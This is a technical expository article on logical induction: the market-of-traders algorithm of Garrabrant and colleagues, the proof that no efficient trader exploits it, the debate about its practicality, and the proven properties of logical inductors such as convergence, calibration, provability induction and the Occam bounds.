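The trading firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the firm uses the standard method of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for at most the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program prints a valid order in that time, the firm uses that order, and otherwise it uses an empty order. The resulting list contains all the efficiently computable traders and nothing else.

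Trader number k joins the firm on day k, so on day n the firm deals with only n traders. It runs each of them under every budget, $1, $2, $3 and so on, and adds up the resulting orders:

Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's order for day n under budget b)

The first trader has weight 1/4 with a budget of $1 and weight 1/8 with a budget of $2, and all the weights add up to 1. The sum has infinitely many terms because each trader appears once for every possible budget. But the firm can calculate a limit on how much any of its n traders could have staked by day n, whatever the prices were. A budget above that limit never restricts a trader, so all the versions of a trader with larger budgets place the same order, and the firm can replace them with a single term.

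The firm never loses more than $2. Version (k, b) can lose at most b dollars, or b × 2^(−k−b) dollars after weighting, and these weighted limits add up to $2 over all k and b.

A trader in the firm need not have a forecast of its own. This differs from the usual way of combining experts, in which a master algorithm averages the experts' forecasts.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the prices

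Each day the firm writes its order using yesterday's prices and those of earlier days, with today's prices left as unknowns. The market maker then solves for today's prices. With P≤ₙ₋₁ for all the prices up to day n − 1, the whole algorithm is

Pₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(P≤ₙ₋₁), P≤ₙ₋₁)

Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits these prices.

1. The trader is on the firm's list, say at number k. The firm leaves out its trades before day k, but these are finitely many and change its worth by at most a fixed amount. So the trader still exploits the market without them.
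2. By the third property of the budgeter, the trader also exploits the market under some budget b.
3. The firm holds this version with weight 2^(−k−b), and everything else it holds loses at most $2. If the version is G dollars ahead in some plausible world, the firm's worth there is at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2.
4. Since G has no upper limit, neither does the firm's worth.
5. But the firm trades against the market maker every day, so its worth is always less than $1.

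Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, and the market is a logical inductor.

Steps 3 and 5 also limit how large G can be. Since 2^(−k−b) × G − 2 is less than 1, G is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). If trader number 10 never falls as much as $5 behind, it gains less than 3 × 2¹⁵ dollars ($98,304) after joining the firm. The limit doubles with each place further down the list. For trader number 100 with the same $5 budget, it is about 10³² dollars.

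### Running time and speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time. They say it depends heavily on the sequence in which the firm lists traders and the market maker lists rational numbers, and they specify neither sequence. For example, if the firm's order involves 20 sentences and the market maker tries only prices in whole cents, there are 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, tables to search. Checking a single table can mean going through 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of truth values. The required precision also doubles every day.

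Even the amount of work per day depends partly on how the days are numbered. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, by one of the framework's inventors, considers an ordinary logical inductor's prices on only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the numbers of the form 2^(2ⁿ). Renumbering these days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on gives a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The old day numbers grow so fast that a trader who takes exponential time in the new number takes only polynomial time in the old one, so the ordinary inductor already guards against that trader. The reverse does not hold. A forecaster whose prices on those days resist exponential-time traders need not be a logical inductor over all days, because good prices on those days do not constrain the prices in between.

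Another difficulty, which faster hardware would not remove, is knowing how many days to run the algorithm. In a logical inductor, the price of every theorem approaches $1. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the inductor is over a theory that can describe all computations, such as Peano arithmetic, no program can calculate, for every theorem and margin (1 cent, for example), a day after which the price is always within that margin of $1.

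If the program existed, we could use it to decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of the sentence. The second looks for a margin and a day for which the program shows that the price is too low for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limit price is below 1 in every logical inductor, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so the program cannot exist.

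### The objection that the algorithm is useless

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". A critical essay went further and likened the algorithm to an "author-bot" that prints every possible string of characters in arbitrary order. Among those who defended the algorithm against this complaint in the discussion in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* was Kosoy, who has developed a more general theory of forecasting along similar lines. She argues that the algorithm was never supposed to be practical, and takes it as a proof that certain long-run standards of good reasoning can be met together. Much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run, and a proof that something is possible often comes well before a practical method.

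Another participant thought this comparison too generous. A slow algorithm is encouraging when a faster one might exist, but it is a theorem that nobody can calculate how long a logical inductor must run before the price of an arbitrary sentence is close to its limit. Even if each day's prices could be computed quickly, one could never run the algorithm long enough to know that the price was close. The paper's other results also guarantee only that some pattern will hold "eventually".

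Kosoy answered that ordinary Bayesian inference has the same feature, since the time it takes to find the right hypothesis depends on how probable that hypothesis was at the start. One can limit the total error without saying when the errors will happen. The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars is a guarantee of this kind. A third participant pointed out such limits, which the paper leaves implicit, and explained that no single limit could cover all traders because a trader can have a hard theorem written into its program. Kosoy added that each guarantee needs only a few particular traders. If the firm stopped at trader number 1,000, every guarantee that needs only the first 1,000 traders would still hold.

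This answers the comparison with the author-bot, because the algorithm does limit what each pattern-spotter can win. But that doesn't make the algorithm useful. If the trader who spots an important pattern is number 100 on the list, the limit is 10³² dollars, which is too high to matter in practice. Listing simple traders first, as Kosoy recommends, helps only to the extent that the important patterns are simple.

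Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that economists, game theorists and designers of AI systems could use logical inductors in theoretical work, in place of models that assume omniscient reasoners. They also suggest an experiment, which they had not tried, in which one would choose a narrow subject and a modest collection of very fast traders, find roughly stable prices by standard approximation methods, and see whether the prices came to fit the logic of the subject. They are hopeful because practical methods of combining experts resemble Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor and often work well. The third participant in the discussion, who also does research on logical induction, doubts that any practical method will look much like the algorithm, because the algorithm has to find a fixed point every day, which is very hard when one knows only that the map is continuous.

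### Does every logical inductor come from a market of traders?

The construction shows that some logical inductors arise from a market of traders. Wentworth argues in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that they all can: for any logical inductor, some market containing all the efficient traders produces exactly the same prices. He draws an analogy with the theorems of decision theory which show that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility.

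Wentworth's argument starts with prices P and a single trader T, then adds a second trader M who always takes the other side, so M = −T. Their orders cancel at P, so P clears the market. Wentworth notes that this proves too much, because it also works for prices that T exploits. He therefore gives both traders budgets. If T exploited P, M's losses would be unlimited and M would go broke. If T has a budget and doesn't exploit P, T's gains have an upper limit. M can never lose more than this limit, so a slightly larger budget keeps M in the market forever.

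This is correct for a single trader T if T has a budget. The budget is needed because a trader with unlimited losses can have unlimited gains without exploiting the market.

To handle all efficient traders at once, Wentworth has M take the other side of their combined order. He says this works for infinitely many traders as long as their total budget is finite, but that condition isn't enough in general. A finite total budget limits the traders' combined losses, while M's loss equals their combined gain. That gain can be infinite even if each trader's gain is limited and the traders are given shrinking weights.

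For any positive number ε, however small, every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic at some point prices some theorem below ε. The proof uses N sentences that refer to their own prices, written so that the only true one is whichever has the lowest price on a chosen day. In the long run the N prices must add up to about $1, so if the chosen day is late enough, the true sentence is priced at about $1/N or less that day, which is below ε when N is large enough. A program can find such theorems by calculating prices and searching for proofs.

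A new list of traders holds all the efficient traders, as before, but only in its odd places. Each even place k holds a trader with one bet written into its program. On a day when a certain theorem costs less than 1/4ᵏ dollars, this trader buys 4ᵏ shares. It spends less than $1 and eventually collects 4ᵏ dollars. With a budget of $1 its weight is 2^(−k−1), so it adds about 2^(k−1) dollars to the combined gains. These amounts grow without limit, while the rest of the list loses at most $2. M would therefore need an infinite budget, even though no single efficient trader exploits the market.

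The argument can be repaired by choosing the weights after the prices P are set. Let G be the most that trader k under budget b ever gains at those prices, and give this version of the trader the weight 2^(−k−b)/(1 + G). All the traders together then gain at most $1, and M can afford to take the other side. Conversely, if the combined gains are bounded under some set of positive weights with finite total risk, no single trader on the list can have unbounded gains. So a market is a logical inductor exactly when such weights exist. But G depends on the whole future of the market, and there is no evident way to calculate it, so it may be impossible to simulate the repaired market.

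If M always places the exact opposite of the other traders' combined order, the orders cancel at *every* price, so the market need not produce P. To fix this, M can also order P(A) − p shares of each sentence A, where P(A) is the day's price in the original market and p is the price on offer. The orders then cancel only when p = P(A). The extra order is zero at that price, so it doesn't change M's losses.

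The 2016 algorithm has no such trader. As a commenter on Wentworth's post observes, no trader in it balances the firm's orders, and the market maker covers whatever small gains are left. Wentworth says that a logical inductor need not work by simulating a market, even if some market has the same prices. In the repaired version, M has to calculate the original market's prices before it can place an order, so the market reproduces P because M has already calculated it.

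## What every logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many results that hold for every logical inductor. To show that the prices have some good property, each proof assumes that they lack it and describes an efficiently computable trader that could then make unlimited gains with limited losses. No efficiently computable trader can do this against a logical inductor, so its prices must have the property. The trader's program only has to exist, so it can contain numbers that nobody knows how to find, such as the day by which a certain price has nearly settled.

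### Prices converge

Suppose that the price of a sentence A never converges. Then there are two prices, say 40 and 60 cents, such that A costs less than 40 cents on infinitely many days and more than 60 cents on infinitely many others. A trader with these two prices in its program buys one share when A costs less than 40 cents, sells it the next time A costs more than 60 cents, and then starts again.

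Each swing earns the trader at least 20 cents, and its gains have no limit. It never holds more than one share, for which it paid less than 40 cents, so its net loss stays below 40 cents in every world. It doesn't need to predict when the price will turn, because it only reacts to each day's price.

The limit of one share is essential. Without it, a trader might buy 10 shares at low prices on successive days and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It would profit from every batch, but the amount it could lose partway through a batch would keep growing, so it would not exploit the market.

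This trader's orders jump at 40 and 60 cents, which the definition of a trader forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the jumps with ramps. If the trader holds H shares at the start of day n, the number it buys that day is

xₙ = (1 − H) × Ind(Pₙ(A) < 0.45) − H × Ind(Pₙ(A) > 0.55)

with a ramp width of 0.05. At 45 cents it buys nothing, at 42.5 cents it buys half of what it needs to have one full share, and at 40 cents or less it buys all of it. Similarly, it starts to sell above 55 cents and has sold everything at 60. H always stays between 0 and 1. Writing H out in full means including the formulas for all the earlier days, which takes only polynomial time.

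To find what this trader earns, compare each trade with the same trade at 50 cents. If every trade had taken place at 50 cents, the trader would have spent exactly 50 cents for each share it still holds, so its cash would never be below −$0.50. In fact, it buys only below 45 cents and sells only above 55, so it does at least 5 cents better on every share. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, its cash is at least

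0.05 × V − 0.50

The trader's shares cannot have negative worth, so its total worth is at least this much in every world. Every time the price rises from below 40 cents to above 60, the trader goes from one full share to none, and it has to buy a full share again before the next rise. Each cycle therefore adds at least 2 to V and at least 10 cents to the guaranteed gain, which is half of what the all-or-nothing trader makes but still enough to exploit the market. The same proof works for a gap of any size, so the price of every sentence A converges to a limit, called the limit price and written P∞(A).

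This argument doesn't depend on proofs, so it also covers undecidable sentences. But it allows the price to swing many times before it settles. Suppose that this trader is number 10 on the trading firm's list in the 2016 algorithm and starts trading on day 10. With a budget of $1, its gains stay below 3 × 2¹¹ dollars, or $6,144, so the price could cross the gap about 61,000 times. A narrower gap or another sentence requires a different trader, which may be much further down the list.

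### Limit prices obey the axioms of probability

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough to make an assignment of numbers to sentences a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with a theory:

- If the theory proves A, then P∞(A) = 1.
- If the theory refutes A, then P∞(A) = 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B).

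For each condition, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that would exploit any market that broke it. The first two traders profit in the same way as the one that kept buying "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. Each starts on a day written into its program, when its sentence has already been proved or refuted and the price has nearly settled. From then on, one buys the theorem every day at less than $1, and the other sells the refuted sentence every day at more than zero.

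The trader for the third condition trades a combination of shares. Suppose A and B cannot both be true and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, while "A or B" settles at 60. The trader sells a share of A and a share of B for a total of 70 cents and buys a share of "A or B" for 60. If A or B is true, it owes $1 on the true one and collects $1 on "A or B". If neither is true, no share pays out. Either way, it keeps 10 cents a day. If "A or B" cost more than the other two together, it would make the opposite trades.

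So in the limit, the prices satisfy all the probability axioms that caused the problem with the digits of π. If A provably implies B, the limit price of A is no higher than that of B, even when both sentences are undecidable. The prices on any single day need not meet this standard of logical omniscience.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit Abram Demski with an earlier algorithm, from 2012, that is also coherent in the limit. Getting every theorem right in the limit is trivial. A forecaster can price every sentence at $0, search for proofs, and raise a sentence's price to $1 when it finds a proof, though it then learns nothing beyond what it has proved.

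### "On time" and "in the limit"

Imagine a slow program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Aₙ is quick to write down, but the only way to prove it is to run the program on input n. Suppose the deductive process doesn't reach the result until day 2ⁿ.

The forecaster that waits for proofs prices A₁₀ at $0 on day 10 and at $1 from day 1,024. Its price for each sentence is right in the limit, but its price for Aₙ on day n is always $0. A logical inductor's price for Aₙ *on day n* approaches $1 as n grows. If day 100 is late enough for the price to be close, the inductor prices A₁₀₀ at nearly $1 about 10³⁰ days before the proof arrives.

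Garrabrant and colleagues define learning "in a timely manner" as follows. Take an efficiently computable list of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, … and an efficiently computable list of target prices p₁, p₂, p₃, … The market prices the sentences on time if, for every margin ε above 0, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(Aₙ) − pₙ| < ε for every n > N

N can be arbitrarily large, so the market may take a very long time to learn the pattern. After that, it is ahead of the proofs by a growing margin.

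Looking at sentence n on day n is a convention, and a faster schedule would also work. A polynomial-time program can skip ahead to sentences 1, 4, 9 and so on, so the price of sentence n² on day n also approaches $1.

### Theorems priced before their proofs arrive

The general result is called provability induction. If an efficient program lists only theorems, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1, and if it lists only sentences that the theory refutes, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 0. This holds however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

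Suppose the result were false, and Aₙ cost less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n. The earlier trader, which bought new theorems at 50 cents and held one share at a time until the proof arrived, would exploit these prices too. To make its orders continuous, the trader starts buying below 95 cents and buys as much as it is allowed at 90 cents or less. It may hold fractions of shares in many sentences, but its holdings in sentences that are still open total at most one share.

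To do this, the trader must check which of its sentences the deductive process has settled, which may take longer than polynomial time. So on day n it spends at most n steps on each check and treats a sentence as open if the check hasn't finished. It may detect a proof long after the proof appears, but it never treats an open sentence as settled.

Suppose the trader has bought S shares in all, for at most 95 cents each. At most one share's worth is in open sentences, so at least S − 1 shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world. Its worth is therefore at least

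(S − 1) − 0.95 × S = 0.05 × S − 1

This is never below −$1, and it has no upper limit if S keeps growing. The trader eventually confirms that its earlier purchases have paid out and can buy again the next time the price drops below 90 cents, so S does keep growing and the trader exploits the market.

Provability induction applies even to sentences about the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, let Aₙ be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each Aₙ is a theorem, because one could in principle prove it by checking every string of up to f(n) symbols. The price of Aₙ on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows.

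Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this alone would not be impressive, because a forecaster could treat every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But suppose that an efficient program lists inconsistent theories whose contradictions take longer and longer to find. "Theory n is inconsistent" is then a theorem for each n, and a logical inductor's price for it also approaches $1 on time. A forecaster that treated every theory as consistent would get these sentences wrong until the contradictions were found.

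Two further results relate the price of Aₙ on day n to its later prices. If the limit prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern, then for large n the price of Aₙ is close to the pattern on day n and stays close on every later day. Even without such a pattern, if from some n onwards every Aₙ will cost at least 90 cents on some day after day n, then Pₙ(Aₙ) is below, say, 80 cents for only finitely many n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares below 80 cents and selling each one when its price came close to 90 cents.

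### Alternatives of which exactly one is true

Provability induction doesn't help predict which number the slow program prints, because "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" are each true for some inputs and false for others. But exactly one of the three is true for each input, so their prices should add up to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a limiting version of this for any fixed number k of efficiently computable lists of sentences. If for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the k sentences numbered n is true, then the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

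If the prices of the ten sentences giving the possible values of digit number 10ⁿ of π add up to $1.10 on infinitely many days, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 in total. At first, all ten sentences may be true in some plausible world, where the trader is $8.90 behind. Once the deductive process has established that exactly one of them is true, the trader owes $1 in every plausible world and is 10 cents ahead. It waits until then to sell another set, so its losses stay limited. If the prices add up to less than $1, it buys a set instead.

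The same holds for any linear inequality between truth values, provided that an efficient program can list the inequalities and the coefficients stay bounded. If Aₙ provably implies Bₙ for every n, the price of Aₙ on day n can exceed the price of Bₙ only by an amount that shrinks to zero. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the prices of the nth group on day n add up to about $3 once n is large, even while individual prices rise and fall as sentences are proved or refuted.

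### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences it prices at 80 cents are true, about 30% of those at 30 cents, and so on. The corresponding theorem for logical inductors applies to any efficiently computable list of decidable sentences A₁, A₂, …. For a price band with rational endpoints a and b, each Aᵢ gets a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its price on day i. The weight is 0 if the price is at most a or at least b, and it rises to 1 along a ramp inside the band. The ramp's width may change from day to day, as long as it is efficiently computable. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted proportion of true sentences up to day n has a limit point between a and b, meaning a value that it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If the proportion converges, its limit is therefore between a and b.

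An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows why the proportion of true sentences can fail to converge even though the prices are sensible. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster is true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. Anyone who can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But each cluster, once complete, makes up at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of true sentences is then at least 90% if the digit was even and at most 10% if it was odd. If both kinds of digit keep turning up, the proportion swings back and forth forever, and the forecaster looks well calibrated only as the proportion passes 50%.

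Calibration is also easy to fake. If every odd-numbered sentence on a list is true and every even-numbered one is false, a price of 50 cents for all of them is perfectly calibrated and ignores an obvious pattern. A test for bias should therefore allow any efficient way of picking out sentences. Let each weight wₙ be a number between 0 and 1 that an efficiently computable trader could use as the size of its order, which means that it may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. The weights must again add up to infinity. With tᵢ = 1 if Aᵢ is true and tᵢ = 0 if it is false, the bias up to day n is the weighted average error

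[w₁(P₁(A₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(Aₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

For an efficiently computable list of decidable sentences, zero is a limit point of this average, and if the average converges, it converges to zero. In the example with odd and even numbers, giving weight 1 to the odd sentences and 0 to the others immediately shows that the price of 50 cents is wrong.

The bias is certain to converge to zero if the chosen days are far enough apart that a trader who bets only on those days can find out how each bet turned out before making the next. Let f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < … be these days, with f(n) greater than n, and let the weights be zero on all other days. A program must be able to compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n), and to settle the sentence for day f(n) within a fixed multiple of f(n + 1) steps. For example, if settling sentence number m takes 2ᵐ steps, the days can be 2,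 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each being 2 to the power of the one before.

### The digits of π and the 10 per cent price

A forecaster that can't calculate digit number 10ⁿ of π by day n should price "it is a 7" at about 10 cents. (Garrabrant and colleagues replace 10ⁿ with the Ackermann function, which grows far faster.) The theorem that implies this price requires a precise definition of "looks random". Take a list of decidable sentences and a collection of weightings, each of which adds up to infinity. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p over that collection if, for every weighting in it, the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p. So none of these weightings can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest.

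The theorem states that if an efficiently computable list of decidable sentences A₁, A₂, … is pseudorandom with frequency p over all the weightings that efficient traders could generate from the market's prices, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p as n grows.

Suppose the digits meet this condition with p = 0.1, but "it is a 7" costs less than 9 cents on day n for infinitely many n. A trader almost the same as the one for provability induction can exploit this. It starts buying when the price is below 9.5 cents and never holds more than one share in total of sentences that are still open. Its purchases are themselves one of the weightings in the definition, so in the long run about a tenth of its shares must pay out, and from some day on the proportion is at least 9.75%. Since the trader pays at most 9.5 cents a share, it then makes at least a quarter of a cent per share on average, and its gains grow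 without limit while the amount it has at risk stays bounded. If the price is too high infinitely often, a similar trader sells. Provability induction is the case p = 1, because when all the sentences are true, the frequency is 100% under every weighting.

So the 10-cent price depends on two assumptions. The first, which nobody has proved, is that sevens appear with the right frequency at these places. The second is that no efficient trader can find a pattern in them, even using the market's own prices. The second assumption can hold for one logical inductor and fail for another. Suppose someone adds to the trading firm's list a slow trader that calculates each digit in full before betting on it. The algorithm still produces prices that no efficient trader can exploit. But the slow trader can't exploit them either, so "it is a 7" must now cost nearly $1 on day n when it is true and almost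 nothing when it is false. The digits are therefore not pseudorandom for this market, because a weighting that follows the prices picks out the sevens.

The clusters of sentences don't count as pseudorandom in this sense, because their overall frequency never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more general version for patient weightings only. A weighting is patient if, for some function f of the same kind as before, the total weight it puts on the days from n to f(n) is at most a fixed amount for every n. If f allows enough time for the digit to become known, a patient bettor can't stake more and more on a single cluster. If the digits are unpredictable, the sentences in the clusters are true half the time when measured with patient weightings, and their prices on day n approach 50 cents. This version also allows the right price to change from day to day.

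### Conditional prices and averages

The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B:

Pₙ(A | B) = Pₙ(A and B) / Pₙ(B)

The formula needs a cap because the market may price "A and B" above B on an early day. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the formula gives 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 (100%) whenever "A and B" costs at least as much as B, including when B costs nothing.

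Despite this patch, conditional prices keep every guarantee. If P is a logical inductor over a theory, its prices conditional on B form a logical inductor over the theory with B added as an axiom. So they converge, are coherent in the limit, and approach $1 on time for any efficiently listed theorems of the larger theory. This result is useful only when the theory doesn't refute B, because every market counts as a logical inductor over a contradictory theory.

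One can also add infinitely many axioms. If an efficient program lists B₁, B₂, B₃, …, and the prices on day n are conditional on the conjunction of the first n, then these conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with the whole list added. A logical inductor that starts with no axioms of arithmetic can therefore become one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on one more axiom each day.

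However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that when the deductive process proves B, the market will change the price of A to its earlier conditional probability given B. In the cone example, the conditional probability of the formula given the match was 83%, but the formula's price after the match is proved could be different. The difference disappears in the long run, because if B is a theorem, the limit price of A equals its limit price given B. But in their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the mechanism that changes prices from day to day is "not very transparent".

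Prices of sentences also yield expected values for unknown quantities. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". For example, let X be a tenth of an unknown digit of π. If each possible value of the digit is priced at 10 cents, then on day 10 the ten sentences should cost 90 cents, 80 cents and so on down to 0, so the expected value is 0.45. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these expected values converge, and that the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values on time. They later use expected values to express a market's estimates of its own future prices.

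### Where any two logical inductors must agree

Consider two logical inductors over the same consistent theory, with different algorithms and perhaps different deductive processes. Their prices can differ on any given day, and so can their limit prices for undecidable sentences, but they must come to agree on the following:

- **Decidable sentences.** Both prices converge to 1 if the theory proves the sentence and to 0 if it refutes it.
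- **Efficiently listed theorems.** Both price sentence number n near $1 on day n once n is large enough, and near 0 if the list consists of refutable sentences.
- **Totals that the theory fixes.** Both sets of prices for k exclusive and exhaustive alternatives come to add up to $1 on time, even if the two markets favour different alternatives.
- **Frequencies.** If a list is pseudorandom relative to both markets, both price sentence number n near the same frequency on day n.
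- **Average prices with feedback.** If the chosen days are far enough apart for the results to come in, and the weights don't depend on either market's prices, the two weighted average prices draw together, because both approach the proportion of true sentences.
- **Consequences of an added axiom.** If the theory together with B proves A, and B is undecidable, both conditional prices of A given B converge to 1, even if one market's limit price for B is 5 cents and the other's is 95.

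## What dominance means

"Dominate" has three meanings in logical induction. A market can dominate a trader, one probability distribution can dominate another, and one forecast can dominate a less accurate one. Every logical inductor dominates all efficiently computable traders, and its limit prices dominate Solomonoff's universal semimeasure. But on any particular day, another forecast may dominate the inductor's prices by being more accurate in every possible world.

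### A market and a trader

Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, defines dominance as the exact opposite of exploitation. The market dominates the trader if the set of the trader's possible worths is unbounded below or bounded above:

| | Possible gains limited | Possible gains unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Possible losses limited | Market dominates trader | Trader exploits market |
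| Possible losses unlimited | Market dominates trader | Market dominates trader |

A logical inductor therefore dominates every efficiently computable trader. The definition doesn't require the trader to lose money. For example, the market dominates the bookie who knows the 87,653rd digit of π, because that bookie can gain no more than 90 cents.

Kosoy's setting is more general than logic. The possible outcomes can be truth assignments, sequences of bits or sequences of real numbers, and a shrinking set of outcomes replaces the growing list of proofs. She ignores limits on computation and shows that for any sequence of traders, some market dominates them all. She later used dominance in a theorem about forecasting observations.

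Because she doesn't need rational prices, her market maker can use an exact fixed point, where the combined order gains nothing. This slightly lowers the limit on what a trader can win. The limit is now the other traders' maximum total weighted loss divided by the trader's own weight. With the weights of the 2016 algorithm, trader number 10 with a $5 budget could win at most $65,531 after joining the firm, instead of $98,304.

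Her definition also requires the market, each day, to give a total probability of 1 to the outcomes that remain possible. Logical inductors need not meet this condition, so one may go on pricing a theorem at 50 cents for a while after its proof arrives.

### Limit prices strictly between 0 and 1

To compare a logical inductor with Solomonoff's mixture, we need some idea of how low the inductor's limit prices can go. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis probability 0 can never raise that probability by conditioning on evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". For a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, the natural version of the rule is to avoid giving a price of 0 or 1 to any sentence that nobody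 has yet proved or refuted.

Logical inductors need not satisfy this version. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. So a logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is changed to 0.

To see why, suppose some efficient trader exploits the market with the ruined day. Its later orders may depend on the prices of day 23, so a second trader copies it with those prices written into its formulas as fixed numbers. In the original market, the copy makes the same trades from day 24 on. The earlier days change its worth by at most a fixed amount, so it exploits the original market too. This is impossible, because the original market is a logical inductor and no efficient trader can exploit one.

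The limit prices follow a version of Cromwell's rule, which the paper calls non-dogmatism. The limit price of a sentence A is above 0 if the theory doesn't refute A, and below 1 if the theory doesn't prove A.

Suppose that the theory doesn't refute A but its price falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, a third when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on, waiting as long as necessary between purchases. It never spends more than $1 in total. On every day, A is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1. After 100 purchases the trader is at least $99 ahead in that world, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If the theory doesn't prove A, the same argument applied to "not A" shows that the price of A can't approach $1, because the limit prices of A and "not A" add up to $1.

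### Theories with infinitely many axioms

A positive limit price for each axiom of a theory doesn't guarantee a positive probability for the whole theory. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. An inductor over pure logic gives the symbol for set membership no fixed meaning. If it priced the axioms as independent fair coin tosses, the first 20 would all hold with a probability of about one in a million, and the whole list with probability 0.

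Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program lists sentences consistent with the theory and with one another, the limit prices of those sentences all stay above some fixed positive number. For example, a program could list the first axiom of ZFC, then the first two axioms joined into one sentence, then the first three, and so on. If ZFC is consistent, the limit prices of these sentences stay above some fixed positive number, so the inductor gives positive probability to ZFC as a whole.

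The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k goes through the list repeatedly and buys at most k + 1 shares in total, always for less than 1/(k + 1) dollars each, so it never spends more than $1. For example, trader 99 buys up to 100 shares for less than a cent each. It buys more as the price falls below a cent, and at half a cent or less it buys all the shares it is still allowed.

If the limit prices had no positive lower bound, every trader in the series would eventually find a sentence cheap enough to spend its whole allowance on. In a world where every sentence on the list is true, trader k's k + 1 shares are worth k + 1 dollars, so it is at least k dollars ahead.

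None of these traders exploits the market alone, because each has limited gains. But one can combine them, giving trader 4 weight 1/2, trader 16 weight 1/4, and in general trader 4ʲ weight 1/2ʲ. Each loses at most $1, so the combination loses at most $1 too. When trader 4ʲ is 4ʲ dollars ahead in some plausible world, the combination is at least 2ʲ − 1 dollars ahead there. Its gains are therefore unlimited, and it exploits the market. If trader k starts on day k, the combination runs only a few traders each day and stays within polynomial time.

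### Occam bounds

The same method shows how far each limit price must stay from 0 and 1. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence A on some fixed universal computer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that

P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A)) if the theory does not refute A

P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(A)) if the theory does not prove A

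These are called the Occam bounds, because the limit prices of simpler sentences must stay further from 0 and 1. The constant C is the same for all sentences but depends on the inductor and the choice of universal computer. If C is 1/100 and the shortest program for an unrefuted sentence has 20 bits, the sentence's limit price is at least about one in a hundred million. With a 40-bit program, the lower bound is about one in a hundred trillion.

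The trader behind the first bound has an allowance of 2^(−κ(A)) dollars for each sentence A. Because the programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, the allowances for all sentences add up to at most $1. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of A when the price is below 2^(−κ(A))/(k + 1), so it stays within the allowance.

No algorithm can compute κ(A), since a shorter program might still be running. But the trader can run more programs for longer each day. Whenever one of them prints A, its length gives a lower bound on the allowance. The trader uses this bound, which approaches the true allowance over time.

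If no constant C worked, then for each k, some unrefuted sentence A would have a limit price below 2^(−κ(A))/(2k + 2), which is half the price at which trader k starts to buy. Trader k would eventually buy k + 1 shares of A. In a plausible world where A is true, the trader would then be at least k dollars ahead, even after spending its whole $1. Combining the traders with the same weights as before gives a trader that exploits the market. Applying the first bound to "not A" gives the second, perhaps with a smaller C because printing "not A" may take a few more bits.

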